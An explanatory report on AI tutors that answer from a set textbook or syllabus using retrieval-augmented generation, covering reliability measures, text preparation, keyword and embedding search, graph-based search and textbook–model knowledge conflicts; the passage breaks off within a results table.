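# AI tutors that answer from a set textbook or syllabus: how reliable they are and what makes them so

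## What a curriculum-grounded tutor is and what it means for one to be reliable

A curriculum-grounded tutor is an AI program that answers students' questions from a fixed body of course material, such as a textbook, a set of lecture slides or an exam board's specification. It is given passages from that material when it writes an answer, whereas a general chatbot relies mostly on what it learned in training. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, describe a typical example, CourseChat, which they built for the business school of the University of Lethbridge in Canada. Students ask questions in ordinary language and get explanations with citations, which they can click to open excerpts from the assigned reading.

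### Stored knowledge and the open book

A language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, writes the tutor's answers. Developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Nobody enters facts one by one, but a program can't reliably continue "water boils at" without something that works like knowledge of boiling points. This knowledge is spread across the parameters. Research papers call it parametric knowledge; "stored knowledge" is a plainer name.

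When a student asks a question and the model has no document to work from, it answers from what it learned in training. The answer is often right for common school topics, but the model states plausible guesses as fluently as facts. Researchers call these guesses hallucinations when they are false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give a model no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess has a better expected score.

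The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program first finds relevant pages and the model then writes its answer using them. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) compares a model without RAG to a student relying on hazy memory, and a model with RAG to a student with an open textbook. RAG takes four steps.

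1. Prepare the sources. Developers cut the source collection (everything the tutor may draw on) into short passages. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, used a prealgebra textbook from OpenStax, a non-profit publisher of free textbooks, and cut it at its sub-sections. The developers of the tutor in *BLADE* (2026) also label each piece with its topic, its learning objectives and the lecture or chapter it came from. Software then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. All this happens before any student arrives, so, as *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) points out, it adds nothing to the computing needed during a conversation.

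2. Search. The program turns the student's question into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. Levonian and colleagues took the single best match. Other systems take several and add keyword search and filters.

3. Hand over the passages. The program pastes what it found into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts writing, along with the question and some instructions. The wording of those instructions matters. Levonian and colleagues wrote a firm version ("Reference content from this textbook section in your response") and a gentle one, which let the model borrow the section's examples and language only where relevant.

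4. Write. The model composes an answer token by token, exactly as it would have done without the passages.

People tend to overestimate the method at that last step, because nothing confines the model to the passages. It still needs its stored knowledge to form sentences and do arithmetic, and outside knowledge (anything in the answer that does not come from the source collection, true or false) can get into the answer too. The passages make a grounded answer much more likely but don't guarantee one.

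Levonian and colleagues note that "retrieval-augmented generation" originally meant a model trained together with its retrieved documents, but people now use the term for almost any combination of a language model and document search.

### Why schools want answers tied to a book

Exams test a set course. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual requires every exam board that offers GCSE mathematics, which most pupils sit at 16, to follow a content document that the government publishes (*GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics*, 2017). A general model has learned from many countries' courses, and nothing in particular keeps its answers within this one. Elsewhere, the constraints go beyond content. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system for science teachers in Bangladesh, whose Class 8 test questions must match the national textbook, be in Bangla and have the intended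 difficulty.

Methods and terms also differ between courses that cover the same mathematics. AQA, one of England's exam boards, calls the lowest point of a U-shaped graph a "turning point" in *3.2.1 Notation, vocabulary and manipulation*, the algebra part of its GCSE specification. An American textbook chapter, OpenStax's *9.6 Graph Quadratic Functions Using Properties*, calls the same point the "vertex" and teaches students to find it together with the graph's axis of symmetry. A tutor that switches between the two terms is mathematically correct but may well confuse a fourteen-year-old. A tutor's method can also differ from the one being taught. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) objects to using models as tutors for word problems partly because they don't solve them by the process that teachers want students to learn.

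Students can't easily check a tutor's answer against what they already know, because they ask about topics they haven't learned yet. Tiffany Li, who studies educational technology at Stevens Institute of Technology, makes this point in Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), and adds that chatbots sound confident enough to win trust they may not deserve. According to Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, this confidence is a design choice, and most public chatbots give assured, eloquent answers by default, even when they are wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) separates errors that students readily notice, which mostly waste their time, from wrong but convincing explanations, which "silently" teach a false concept. The second kind is the reason to base answers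 on a textbook, since a citation gives students something to check the answer against, provided they look it up.

### Correctness, faithfulness and curriculum fit

People who call a tutor "accurate" may mean any of three things. Correctness is whether the answer is true, or matches a teacher's reference answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the passages that the tutor received support the claims in its answer. Curriculum fit is whether the answer uses the content, methods, terms and depth that the course and its exam expect. (Many papers say "groundedness" for faithfulness. Levonian and colleagues follow a stricter usage, in which a faithful response has to be grounded and also answer the question well.)

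One question is enough to pull the three apart. A student asks for the lowest point of the curve y = x² − 6x + 11. The textbook's method is completing the square. Half of −6 is −3, and (x − 3)² multiplies out to x² − 6x + 9, which is 2 short of the original expression. So

y = (x − 3)² + 2.

A square is never negative, so the smallest it can be is zero. This happens at x = 3, where y = 2, so the lowest point is (3, 2). Here are four answers a tutor might give.

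| The tutor's answer | Correct? | Faithful? | Fits the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the square as in the book and gets (3, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets the derivative, 2x − 6, equal to zero and gets (3, 2) | Yes | Only the final point | No |
| Follows a misprinted page, (x − 3)² − 2, and gets (3, −2) | No | Yes | The method does, the result doesn't |
| Claims that x is half of −6 and gets (−3, 38) | No | No | No |

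The derivative measures how steep the curve is at each point, and the steepness is zero at the bottom, so the calculus answer is correct, but it is outside the course. The AQA algebra content for GCSE has higher-tier students deduce turning points by completing the square and contains no differentiation. Using derivatives to find maxima and minima comes in AQA's *3.8 G*, part of the A-level course that students take after GCSE. A tutor that explains the problem this way is using a method the student has not yet been taught. *EduWild* (2026), which catalogues the failures of chatbots that teachers set up, lists this kind of failure as "misjudged level".

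It is less clear whether the student would lose marks for using derivatives. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1H Higher Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) instructs examiners to credit any valid method, so derivatives should be accepted on a question that doesn't prescribe one. But some questions do. On one of them, students who gave the right answer without the required algebra got only one mark, according to AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1H Paper 1 (Non-calculator) Higher Report on the examination* (2025). A tutor that follows the textbook too strictly might make the opposite mistake and tell a student who did use derivatives that the work is wrong. *EduWild* classifies this as a "false error" and gives the example of a bot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

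A misprint shows why grounding an answer in a textbook doesn't guarantee that it is true. Suppose the printer put a minus sign where the plus should be. At x = 3 the original expression gives 9 − 18 + 11, which is 2, but a tutor that finds the right page, follows it exactly and cites it will give a different answer. That wrong answer would still score perfectly on a measure of faithfulness. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), a paper about detecting unfaithful answers, concedes that bad sources can still mislead a faithful system, and calls for systems that judge the quality of a passage before following it. *When Context Misleads* (2026) goes further and treats factuality and faithfulness as a trade-off. A tutor can usually achieve both when the textbook is sound, but has to give up one when the page is wrong.

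The answer (−3, 38) comes from an invented rule, that the x-coordinate is half the coefficient of x. The correct rule is *minus* half the coefficient, which gives 3. No passage contains the invented rule, so this is a plain hallucination of the kind grounding is supposed to prevent.

A tutor can score high on one of the three properties and low on another. If the search finds nothing and the model completes the square from stored knowledge, the answer is correct and fits the course, but no passage supports it. If somebody has added an A-level book to the source collection, the derivative answer can be correct and fully faithful to that book but wrong for this student.

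### Where reliability can be lost

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reliable system as one that consistently performs as expected and gives accurate results under varied conditions. To meet this definition, a grounded tutor must have all three properties when a student asks an unusual question in week nine, as well as in a demonstration. It can fail to do so in six main places.

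- The source may contain an error, or the software that scanned it may have turned a plus into a minus.
- The search may miss the right passage, or find it and then discard it as not relevant enough.
- The passage and the model's stored knowledge may conflict, and the model may follow the wrong one.
- The question may fall outside the scope of the material, and the tutor may fill the gap with outside knowledge or turn away a student whom it should have helped.
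- The answer may be true and well supported but lack the working, wording or depth that the exam standard requires.
- The source collection may hold the wrong version, such as last year's syllabus or another teacher's slides.

These faults all look the same to the student, who sees only a bad answer. Shapiro and Lindemann make diagnosing them a central question of their paper, because a larger model fixes only some of them. They also point to one that is easy to overlook. If a student who has just read about net present value types "Can you show me that with numbers?", the program must work out what "that" refers to before it can run a useful search. Ni and colleagues warn that errors compound from stage to stage and become hard to trace. Faults can even hide each other. If a model ignores a misprinted page and answers correctly from stored knowledge, nobody finds out that the page is wrong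 or that the tutor ignores pages.

### Retrieval, a long prompt or further training

A developer can also ground a model in the book without search, by pasting the entire book into the prompt or training the model further on the book's contents.

Retrieval can guarantee control over the evidence the model receives. CourseChat keeps a separate collection for each course offering, even for two sections of the same course with different instructors, and a search for one offering cannot return material from another. Ordinary program code enforces this separation, so it holds whatever the model does. Updating the tutor means replacing files, and the interface can show the student the passage the model received. But, as Shapiro and Lindemann stress, control over the evidence does not make the answer correct, and an answer can link to a real passage and still misrepresent it.

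Pasting the whole book into the prompt removes the need for a search, which might miss the right page. Many current models accept prompts long enough for this, but smaller set-ups don't. In its developers' trials, CourseChat's model had room for 8,192 tokens, perhaps 6,000 English words, while the material for four of its courses came to 15,730 passages. Even when the book fits, the model may not use the right page. Shapiro and Lindemann cite earlier experiments in which models made poorer use of information in the middle of a long prompt. Those experiments covered particular models, and Shapiro and Lindemann treat them as a reason to test, which seems right. A whole book also includes later chapters, so the tutor may use a method that the class hasn't learned yet.

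Further training changes the model's stored knowledge. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) describes one way to prepare the training material, in which a language model receives a textbook section and writes self-contained answers to questions about it, with instructions not to invent anything. This training can make a model more likely to use the book's terms and methods without having to look anything up when a student asks a question. However, it gives the weakest guarantees of the three approaches. The new material does not reliably replace what the model had already learned. Answers come without a source passage, so neither student nor teacher can see whether a sentence came from the book. The model also has to be trained again for each new edition.

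Developers can combine the methods, for instance by training a model on a course's style and having it search the book for content. Whichever methods they use, they need the right to use the book. The licence on one OpenStax algebra course bars anyone from training a language model on the text, or otherwise feeding it into one, without written permission. That wording seems to cover retrieval and long prompts as well as training.

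## Preparing the textbook and finding the right passage

A school that has permission to use a book still has to turn it into text that a program can search. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because teachers look at the printed book, students look at the tutor's answers, and hardly anyone reads the converted text. *Retrieval-Augmented Tutoring for Algorithm Tracing and Problem-Solving in AI Education* (Jain, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a good running example because it reports nearly every setting of its tutor, KITE (Knowledge-Informed Tutoring Engine). KITE helps students in an introductory AI course understand algorithms and trace them by hand.

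### From a PDF to searchable passages

Preparation starts with extracting the text. A PDF mostly records where each character sits on the page, so a program has to determine which characters belong to a sentence and which to a caption or a table. KITE's software extracts the text one page at a time, which lets the tutor trace a passage back to its place in the document. A scanned page is an image, so it has no characters to extract. *TeachMateGPT*, the system that writes test questions for science teachers in Bangladesh, uses ordinary extraction where the textbook file contains text and transcribes the rest with GPT-4o, a model that can read images.

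The software then removes headers, footers and page numbers. KITE's software checks the first and last two lines of every page and deletes those that recur across pages. Anything left behind can make the right text much harder to find. Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, built a small search system over thirteen student theses, and rows of dots from the tables of contents survived their cleaning. For questions about a thesis's author, title or supervisors, the median score for finding the right text was zero, and they attribute much of this to the leftover dots. Cleaning can also remove too much. KITE's software deletes "special characters" as well, which is probably harmless in prose but can remove mathematical notation from a mathematics book.

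The next step is to split the textbook into passages. According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), long passages give the model more context but bring in irrelevant material, while short ones are easier to find but may not make sense alone. KITE uses short passages of about 500 characters, or 125 tokens. It keeps the section headings and repeats about 100 characters from the end of each passage at the start of the next, so that a sentence near the boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them.

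*TeachMateGPT* avoids choosing one size. Its developers cut the same Bangla science textbook, 156 pages in 14 chapters, at three levels.

| Level | Number of passages | Maximum length (characters) | Overlap (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, for chapter-level context | 181 | 3,600 | 650 |
| Middle, for a single concept | 255 | 1,900 | 320 |
| Fine, for definitions and facts | 357 | 1,100 | 180 |

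Each of the 793 passages also has links to the larger passage that contains it and to its neighbours. If the search matches a definition, the program can follow these links to the surrounding lesson. When the developers removed this index, the share of retrieved material that a model judge rated relevant fell from 0.92 to 0.73.

More elaborate ways of splitting a text don't always improve retrieval. Some systems group sentences with similar meanings, wherever they appear in the text. Kreileder and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on questions about the content of the theses. Cutting at natural boundaries such as paragraphs and sentences gave a median retrieval score of about 0.5, cutting every 150 words gave 0.3, and grouping by meaning did worse than both. They used thirteen documents and small models on modest hardware, so this is weak evidence about textbooks. Still, a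 textbook's author has already divided it into sections, and it seems sensible to use those divisions before computing new ones.

The last step is labelling. A program or a person labels each passage with its subject, grade, chapter and perhaps learning objective, so that a search can leave out material the student shouldn't see. In *CHSR-RRF*, Ateya, Ndum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of filtering with 61 questions on a collection of 74,018 passages for Cameroon's Ordinary and Advanced Level school-leaving exams. Without filtering, 76% of the results came from the wrong subject or level. Restricting the search to passages with the right labels reduced this to 17%. Searching everything and then discarding the wrong results left no results for any question. Ateya and colleagues describe this as the unavoidable result of filtering too late, but that can't fully explain it, since about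 a quarter of the unfiltered results were in scope and a working filter should have kept some of them.

The experiment shows that labels keep wrong material out. It doesn't show that they bring the right material in. Even the best version found a passage with all the expected labels, including the question number where there was one, for fewer than 7% of the questions. Part of the trouble was the labels themselves. The year was missing from 27% of passages, and the software had filed mark schemes as ordinary solutions, so a search restricted to mark schemes came back empty. Students don't supply the missing information either. Only 45 of the full set of 126 test questions named the exam level. A tutor should therefore take the level from the course a student is enrolled in, which is in effect what CourseChat does by keeping a separate collection for each course. (Labels can also record the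 edition of a syllabus, which becomes important once the curriculum changes.)

### What the passages leave out

Figures are the most obvious loss when preparing a textbook for an AI tutor. *TeachMateGPT* works only with text, so circuit diagrams, ray diagrams and drawings of cells either turn into words or disappear. Its developers say it can't write questions built around a diagram, which are standard in Bangladesh's board exams. A tutor with a similar text-only index would have trouble with chapters that rely on diagrams, such as those on light and electric circuits.

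Plain text extraction often damages equations. It can turn x² into x2, or lose the bar of a fraction. Even an undamaged formula is hard to search for. In the Cameroonian collection, keyword search split formulas like KE = ½mv² at their operators. Embedding search, which compares vectors, did little better, because a formula typed by a student looks quite unlike the same formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. After Ateya and colleagues rewrote the collection's formulas in a uniform way, recall on formula questions rose from 5% to 22%, although they took the second measurement on a larger set of questions and with a simpler search. A vision model can also transcribe every page into LaTeX. This keeps the structure of the equations, but the model can introduce errors, such as a wrong sign, that weren't in the printed book.

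Extracting text from a table loses the link between each number and its row and column headings. The result may be a meaningless string of cells, which vectors represent poorly. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a splitting method that helps by following the document's structure and keeping related table rows, list items or lines of code in one passage.

The hardest loss to notice is that of a condition stated earlier in the book. Suppose a section on graphs opens with "throughout this section, a is positive", and two pages later the book says that the curve y = ax² + bx + c has its lowest point at x = −b/2a. A student asks about y = −x² + 6x. The search finds the statement about the lowest point, which matches the question closely, and the model uses it to answer that the lowest point is at x = 3. But a is negative here, so x = 3 is the *highest* point. The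 answer is wrong even though it follows an exact quotation from a correct book. An overlap of 100 characters between passages is too short to include the condition.

There are several partial remedies. A program can search short passages but give the model a longer one that contains the match, which *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* calls "small2big". It can also follow links to fetch neighbouring passages, as TeachMateGPT does. Or a language model can write a short summary of the document, which the software adds to the start of every passage before making the vectors. The summary helps the search identify a passage's topic, but it is unlikely to include a restriction on one letter. Some newer systems skip extraction and search images of the pages. *IRPAPERS* (2026) describes models that store a vector for each small patch of a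 page image instead of one for the whole page. This could keep diagrams and equations searchable, but the model that writes the answer must also be able to read images.

### Keyword search and embedding search

Most tutors find passages by matching words, by comparing vectors, or by some mixture of the two. The standard formula for matching words is BM25 (short for "Best Match 25"), which dates from the 1990s and involves no training. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives it in this form, for a question q and a passage d:

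score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the terms t in the question. IDF(t), the "inverse document frequency", gives more weight to terms that appear in fewer passages, so "denitrification" counts for much more than "process". f(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and avgdl is the average passage length. Developers choose the constants k₁ and b, commonly 1.5 and 0.75.

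The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise a passage's score. In a passage of average length, a term contributes 1 times its weight if it occurs once, 1.43 times if it occurs twice, and 2.17 times if it occurs ten times. However often it appears, the contribution never reaches 2.5 times its weight. The fraction also corrects for length, since a long passage is more likely to contain any given word by accident. In a passage twice as long as the average, a single occurrence contributes 0.69 times the term's weight instead of 1.

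BM25 fails when the student's question and the book use different words. If a passage in a biology textbook is about "halophiles" and a student asks which microbes can survive in a very salty lake, the question and the passage may share no important words.

Embedding search is meant to solve this problem. It usually measures how close two vectors are by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

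The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and give 0. KITE's vectors have 3,072 numbers each. The vectors for a question about salty lakes and a passage about halophiles can point in similar directions, even if the two texts share no important word. The weakness is the reverse of BM25's, because the vectors for two pages about closely related theorems can point in almost the same direction even though only one page contains the term the student asked about.

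### Hybrids and reranking

KITE uses both kinds of search, in a pipeline of five steps.

1. Embedding search picks the 50 passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
2. The program scores these 50 again, with cosine similarity contributing 70% of the score and BM25 30%.
3. It penalises passages that repeat one another. The score becomes 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × diversity, so a slightly less relevant passage can beat a near-copy of one that the program has already chosen.
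4. A reranker reorders what remains. This is a small model that reads the question and a passage together and rates how well they match. Embedding search can't do that, since it has to compute the passage vectors before anyone has asked anything. Reading every pair is slow, which is why this step comes late and covers only a few dozen passages.
5. The program raises the scores of official course materials and keeps the best eight passages, about 1,000 tokens in all, for the model that writes the answer. (In KITE's published evaluation it kept five.)

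BM25 only rescores passages that embedding search has already found, so if the one passage with the right technical term comes 51st in step 1, BM25 never scores it. Other systems run the two searches separately over the whole collection and merge the lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion, in which a passage receives 1/(60 + rank) from each list it appears in. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, roughly twice the score of a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other.

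Developers differ over the other settings too. *BLADE*, a tutor for a university course on language processing, gives the two kinds of search equal weight, uses passages of up to 512 tokens, and has a language model filter the top 20 candidates. Neither team reports comparing different settings, so the numbers look more like reasonable defaults than findings.

*TeachMateGPT* compared hybrid search with each of its parts, BM25 and embeddings, used alone. The system refuses to write a question when the retrieved passages cover too few of the requested concepts. It refused 2 of 16 requests with hybrid search, 3 with BM25 and 5 with embeddings. This order is plausible, because a single misread character can change the meaning of a scanned word but leaves the surrounding words intact for BM25 to match. However, a difference of one or three refusals in 16 requests is weak evidence.

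### How often the search succeeds

Researchers usually measure search by recall at k, which is the share of relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If every question has one right passage, this is the share of questions for which that passage is in the top k. Recall at 1 matters when the tutor sends a student to a particular page. Recall at 5 or 10 matters more when the tutor gives several passages to a model, because it limits how many answers can be based on the right evidence.

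The largest test on school textbooks comes from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *KnowShiftQA*. They took open textbooks in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and history, divided them into 2,205 passages averaging 437 words, and wrote 3,005 questions with the help of a language model. (They also altered facts in the books, in order to study what models do when a book contradicts them.)

| Search method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 |
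|---|---|---|
| Contriever, an embedding model without special training | 53.2% | 81.8% |
| Ada-002, OpenAI's embedding model | 79.2% | 95.4% |
| BM25 | 82.7% | 95.3% |
| Hybrid: Ada-002's top six, reordered by BM25 | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Best embedding model, fine-tuned on the textbooks | 88.0% | 99.5% |

BM25, a free formula from the 1990s, put the right passage first more often than a commercial neural model. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of school subjects. Textbooks use technical terms consistently, each term is concentrated in a few passages, and a question about the topic nearly always contains it. BM25 gives such terms the most weight. When they had a language model rewrite the questions before the BM25 search, recall at 1 fell to 78.9%, possibly because the rewriting replaced some exact terms with paraphrases.

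But the advantage depends on the question. On the shortest type, averaging 12 words, Ada-002 beat BM25 by 82.3% to 79.3%. On the longest, averaging 21 words, BM25 won by 84.2% to 73.0%, since longer questions give it more words to match. Physics was an exception among the subjects, with Ada-002 ahead by 82.1% to 74.6%. Students who type a few vague words into a chat window are probably closer to the short questions, or worse, so these results may overstate how well keyword search would work for them. A hybrid is the safer choice for a real course, even though its gain here was under two percentage points.

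The 88.0% needs more caution because Zheng and colleagues don't mention keeping any questions back for the test. They fine-tuned the embedding model, which means they trained it further, on pairs of questions and passages from the textbooks. If they tested it on the same questions, some of the improvement is memorization. To copy the method, a school would also need questions already matched to the passages that answer them.

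Mathematics is a harder case, because neighbouring pages share most of their vocabulary. *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested search on an undergraduate textbook, *An Infinite Descent into Pure Mathematics*. A vision model transcribed the book's 628 pages, and a language model wrote one question per page. Two of the researchers, who had taken courses that used the book, removed the poor questions, leaving 477. The task was to find the page each question came from.

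The best of five embedding models, voyage-3-large, ranked the right page first for 68.6% of questions, in the top five for 95.8% and in the top ten for 99.4%. The keyword-search method BM25 ranked the right page first for 57.9% of questions, more than three of the embedding models, including OpenAI's (54.9%). But OpenAI's model ranked the right page in the top five more often than BM25 did.

Chen and colleagues looked at the 150 questions for which voyage-3-large put a wrong page first. In 63.3% of these failures the page came from the right chapter, and the median distance from the right page was three pages. They argue that such near misses still have teaching value, for instance when a student who asks about a proof lands on the page that states the theorem. This is fair for a student with the book open, who can turn the page, but a model given only the retrieved pages may lack a condition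 or the next step of the proof. In about a third of the failures the page came from a different chapter, often because the chapters share terminology.

The test may be too easy because, on average, 72% of the words in a question also appeared on its source page, and real students' questions are unlikely to match the text that closely. It may also be too strict, because the scoring accepts only the page that the question came from, even if the same definition appears on other pages.

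Better search made little difference to the answers. Chen and colleagues scored each answer by F1, which measures how many words it shares with a reference answer. An older model, gpt-4o-mini, scored 0.475 without the book and between 0.514 and 0.552 with it. Having voyage-3-large return ten pages instead of one raised its chance of including the right page by 31 percentage points, but the answer score only rose from 0.523 to 0.547. Extra pages add noise as well as evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that F1 is crude, because two equivalent formulas can share very few symbols. The book helped a weaker model more, raising the score of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model they ran on their own machines, from 0.276 to 0.384.

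Reranking, which KITE relies on, did not reliably help here. The study's earlier version, *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering on Math Textbook* (2025), reports that using gpt-4o-mini to reorder the top five pages lowered the share of questions for which the right page ranked first from 68.6% to 59.3% with voyage-3-large, but raised it from 54.9% to 58.5% with OpenAI's embedding model. A reranker can only improve a list if it ranks pages better than the search that produced it. gpt-4o-mini also sometimes listed pages that the search had not returned. KITE's reranker can't do this because it only scores passages, and Chen and colleagues suggest trying rerankers of that kind. Current language models might do better than gpt-4o-mini, but a developer should compare results with and without reranking before adopting it.

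### Searching a graph of the book

All these methods return separate passages, which doesn't suit a question like "how does the idea of proof develop over the book?" In GraphRAG, Microsoft's version of graph-based search, a language model instead reads the whole source collection beforehand, lists the people, places and concepts in it, and records how they relate. The software joins these into a network, and the model summarises each cluster of connected items. "Local" search collects information connected to the items a question mentions, while "global" search combines the summaries from the whole network.

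GraphRAG is the wrong tool for looking up a page. On the mathematics textbook, its results included the right page for 84.5% of questions with one language model and 91.4% with another. It needed about 47,000 tokens of material per question, as much text as some sixty pages of the book. Ordinary search reached 95.8% with five pages, about 3,700 tokens. GraphRAG's answers scored about 0.525, no better than answers based on a single page from most of the embedding models.

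Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, give graph search a fairer chance by including broad questions. They built a set of 3,176 questions on two novels, six historical works, a group of computer science texts and a microbiology textbook. Of these, 2,734 were "specific" questions answered in a single paragraph, 309 were "sectional" questions that needed something like a chapter, and 133 were "thematic" questions about a whole work, such as what the Whaleman's Chapel represents in *Moby-Dick*. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question using OpenAI's vector search, GraphRAG Local and GraphRAG Global in turn. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then compared the answers in pairs. A system's win rate is its wins plus half its ties, divided by the number of comparisons, so 0.5 is average.

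Vector search gave the most direct answers to specific questions in all four subjects, with win rates from 0.68 to 0.88. GraphRAG Global won on comprehensiveness for every type of question. On agreement with the reference answer, the type of question mattered a great deal. In history, vector search had 0.63 on specific questions against 0.21 for GraphRAG Global, but on thematic questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.87. (The paper calls this criterion "faithfulness", but it measures correctness, as the judge compared answers with a reference and not with the retrieved passages.)

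The result for the microbiology book, the only school-style textbook in the set, is unclear. In the paper's results table, GraphRAG Global beats vector search on this book even for specific questions, 0.69 to 0.32. But the paper's text attributes some of the table's science figures to literature, and describes the science results as similar to those for computer science. If the table's science and literature columns are swapped, vector search easily won on specific science questions. The study is therefore better evidence for a general pattern, that narrow questions suit vector search and broad ones suit graph search, than for any claim about textbooks.

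The difference in time and expense is much clearer. Jain, Cui and Chen recorded how long it took to prepare the texts and to answer questions, and counted calls to a language model as a stand-in for money spent. The textbooks in the table come from their second case study, which used Zheng and colleagues' altered books.

| Source collection | Preparation: vector search | Preparation: GraphRAG | Time per question: vector / Local / Global |
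|---|---|---|---|
| One subject, about 400,000 words | 11 seconds | 36 minutes, 4,025 calls | 4.7 / 36.5 / 70.1 seconds |
| One school textbook | 6 seconds | 18 minutes, 2,038 calls | 5.0 / 35.6 / 39.4 seconds |
| Thirty passages, about 9,500 words | 4 seconds | 3 minutes, 112 calls | 3.9 / 34.6 / 42.1 seconds |
| One passage, about 315 words | 4 seconds | 48 seconds, 10 calls | 3.1 / 9.4 / 10.0 seconds |

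Preparing the book takes 36 minutes, but a school only has to do it once a year for all the students who use it, so this is not a big obstacle. The wait of half a minute or more for each answer is a bigger problem in a conversation. Faster models would shorten that wait, but they would also speed up vector search.

The evidence on quality is weak because it all comes from the model judge. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Jain, Cui and Chen showed each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts. They cite earlier work in which model judges were as consistent as people, but report no check of this judge against teachers. A win rate shows only which of two answers the judge preferred, and both may be wrong. Models from one family wrote the questions, gave the answers and judged them. GPT-4.1 wrote the thematic questions from a summary of summaries of each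 text. GraphRAG Global also answers from summaries, so these questions may favour what such summaries tend to keep.

Jain, Cui and Chen also tried combining the methods, using a small model to send each question to whichever of vector search, GraphRAG Local and GraphRAG Global seemed to suit it best. On agreement with the reference answers, the combination beat vector search in 68.5% of comparisons and GraphRAG Global in 60.2%. It lost to vector search on directness, and to GraphRAG Global on comprehensiveness and on how well an answer would help a student learn. It took 45 seconds per question on average, nearly ten times as long as vector search alone. That is a long wait for a tutor that mostly explains definitions and worked examples, where a hybrid search over well-prepared passages looks like the better place to start. There is more reason to accept the delay in a literature course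 with a few set texts, where students ask about themes and can wait for an answer.

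## When the textbook and the model disagree

Even when the search puts the right passage in the prompt, that passage may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and nothing in retrieval-augmented generation itself determines which of the two the answer will follow.

### How conflicts arise

Some conflicts arise because the textbook or the model is out of date. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in 2022, when China had the largest population in the world. India overtook China in April 2023, so a newer geography textbook gives a different answer from the model. In other cases the textbook is the older source. An astronomy textbook from before 2006 lists Pluto as a planet, but the model behind a school's tutor has learned otherwise.

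Regional differences cause conflicts in which neither answer is wrong. Many Latin American schools teach that America is one continent, while schools in the United States count two. A model is trained on both versions and may well give the one more common in English.

School science also simplifies on purpose. Pupils learn that an atom's first three electron shells hold 2, 8 and 8 electrons, which works for the first twenty elements, but the third shell can hold 18. Whoever wrote the textbook probably knew this and left it out.

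Finally, some disagreements come from plain errors, such as the misprinted minus sign in the lowest-point example or a mistake in converting the book to text.

A good tutor would respond differently to an old population figure, a regional convention, a simplification and a misprint. But the prompt doesn't indicate which of these caused the disagreement.

### Testing models on altered textbooks

Real conflicts are scattered through textbooks and hard to collect, so Zheng and colleagues created their own by altering facts in school textbooks. The resulting dataset, KnowShiftQA, has 3,005 questions in five subjects. They used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help extract facts from textbook paragraphs and turn them into multiple-choice questions. For each question, they replaced the right answer throughout the paragraph with a plausible wrong one and adjusted the surrounding statements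 to match. Postgraduate students checked the results.

One biology paragraph originally described halophiles as "salt-loving" microbes found in the Great Salt Lake and the Dead Sea. In the altered version, they are "pressure-loving" and live in the Mariana Trench. The question asks where halophiles typically live, and its four options include high salt and high pressure. Only high pressure counts as correct, so a model that ignores the book and gives the true answer, high salt, gets no credit.

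The questions come in five types. The table gives an example of each, with the accuracy of a small open model (Llama 3 8B), a leading commercial model of the time (GPT-4o) and the best model in the test (o1-preview).

| Type and number of questions | Example, with the original and altered answers | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple direct, 610 | What light do night-vision goggles detect? Infrared → ultraviolet | 90.3% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
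| Multi-hop direct, 655 | Who developed an equation that can calculate a particle's wavelength? Louis de Broglie → Maurice de Broglie | 88.9% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
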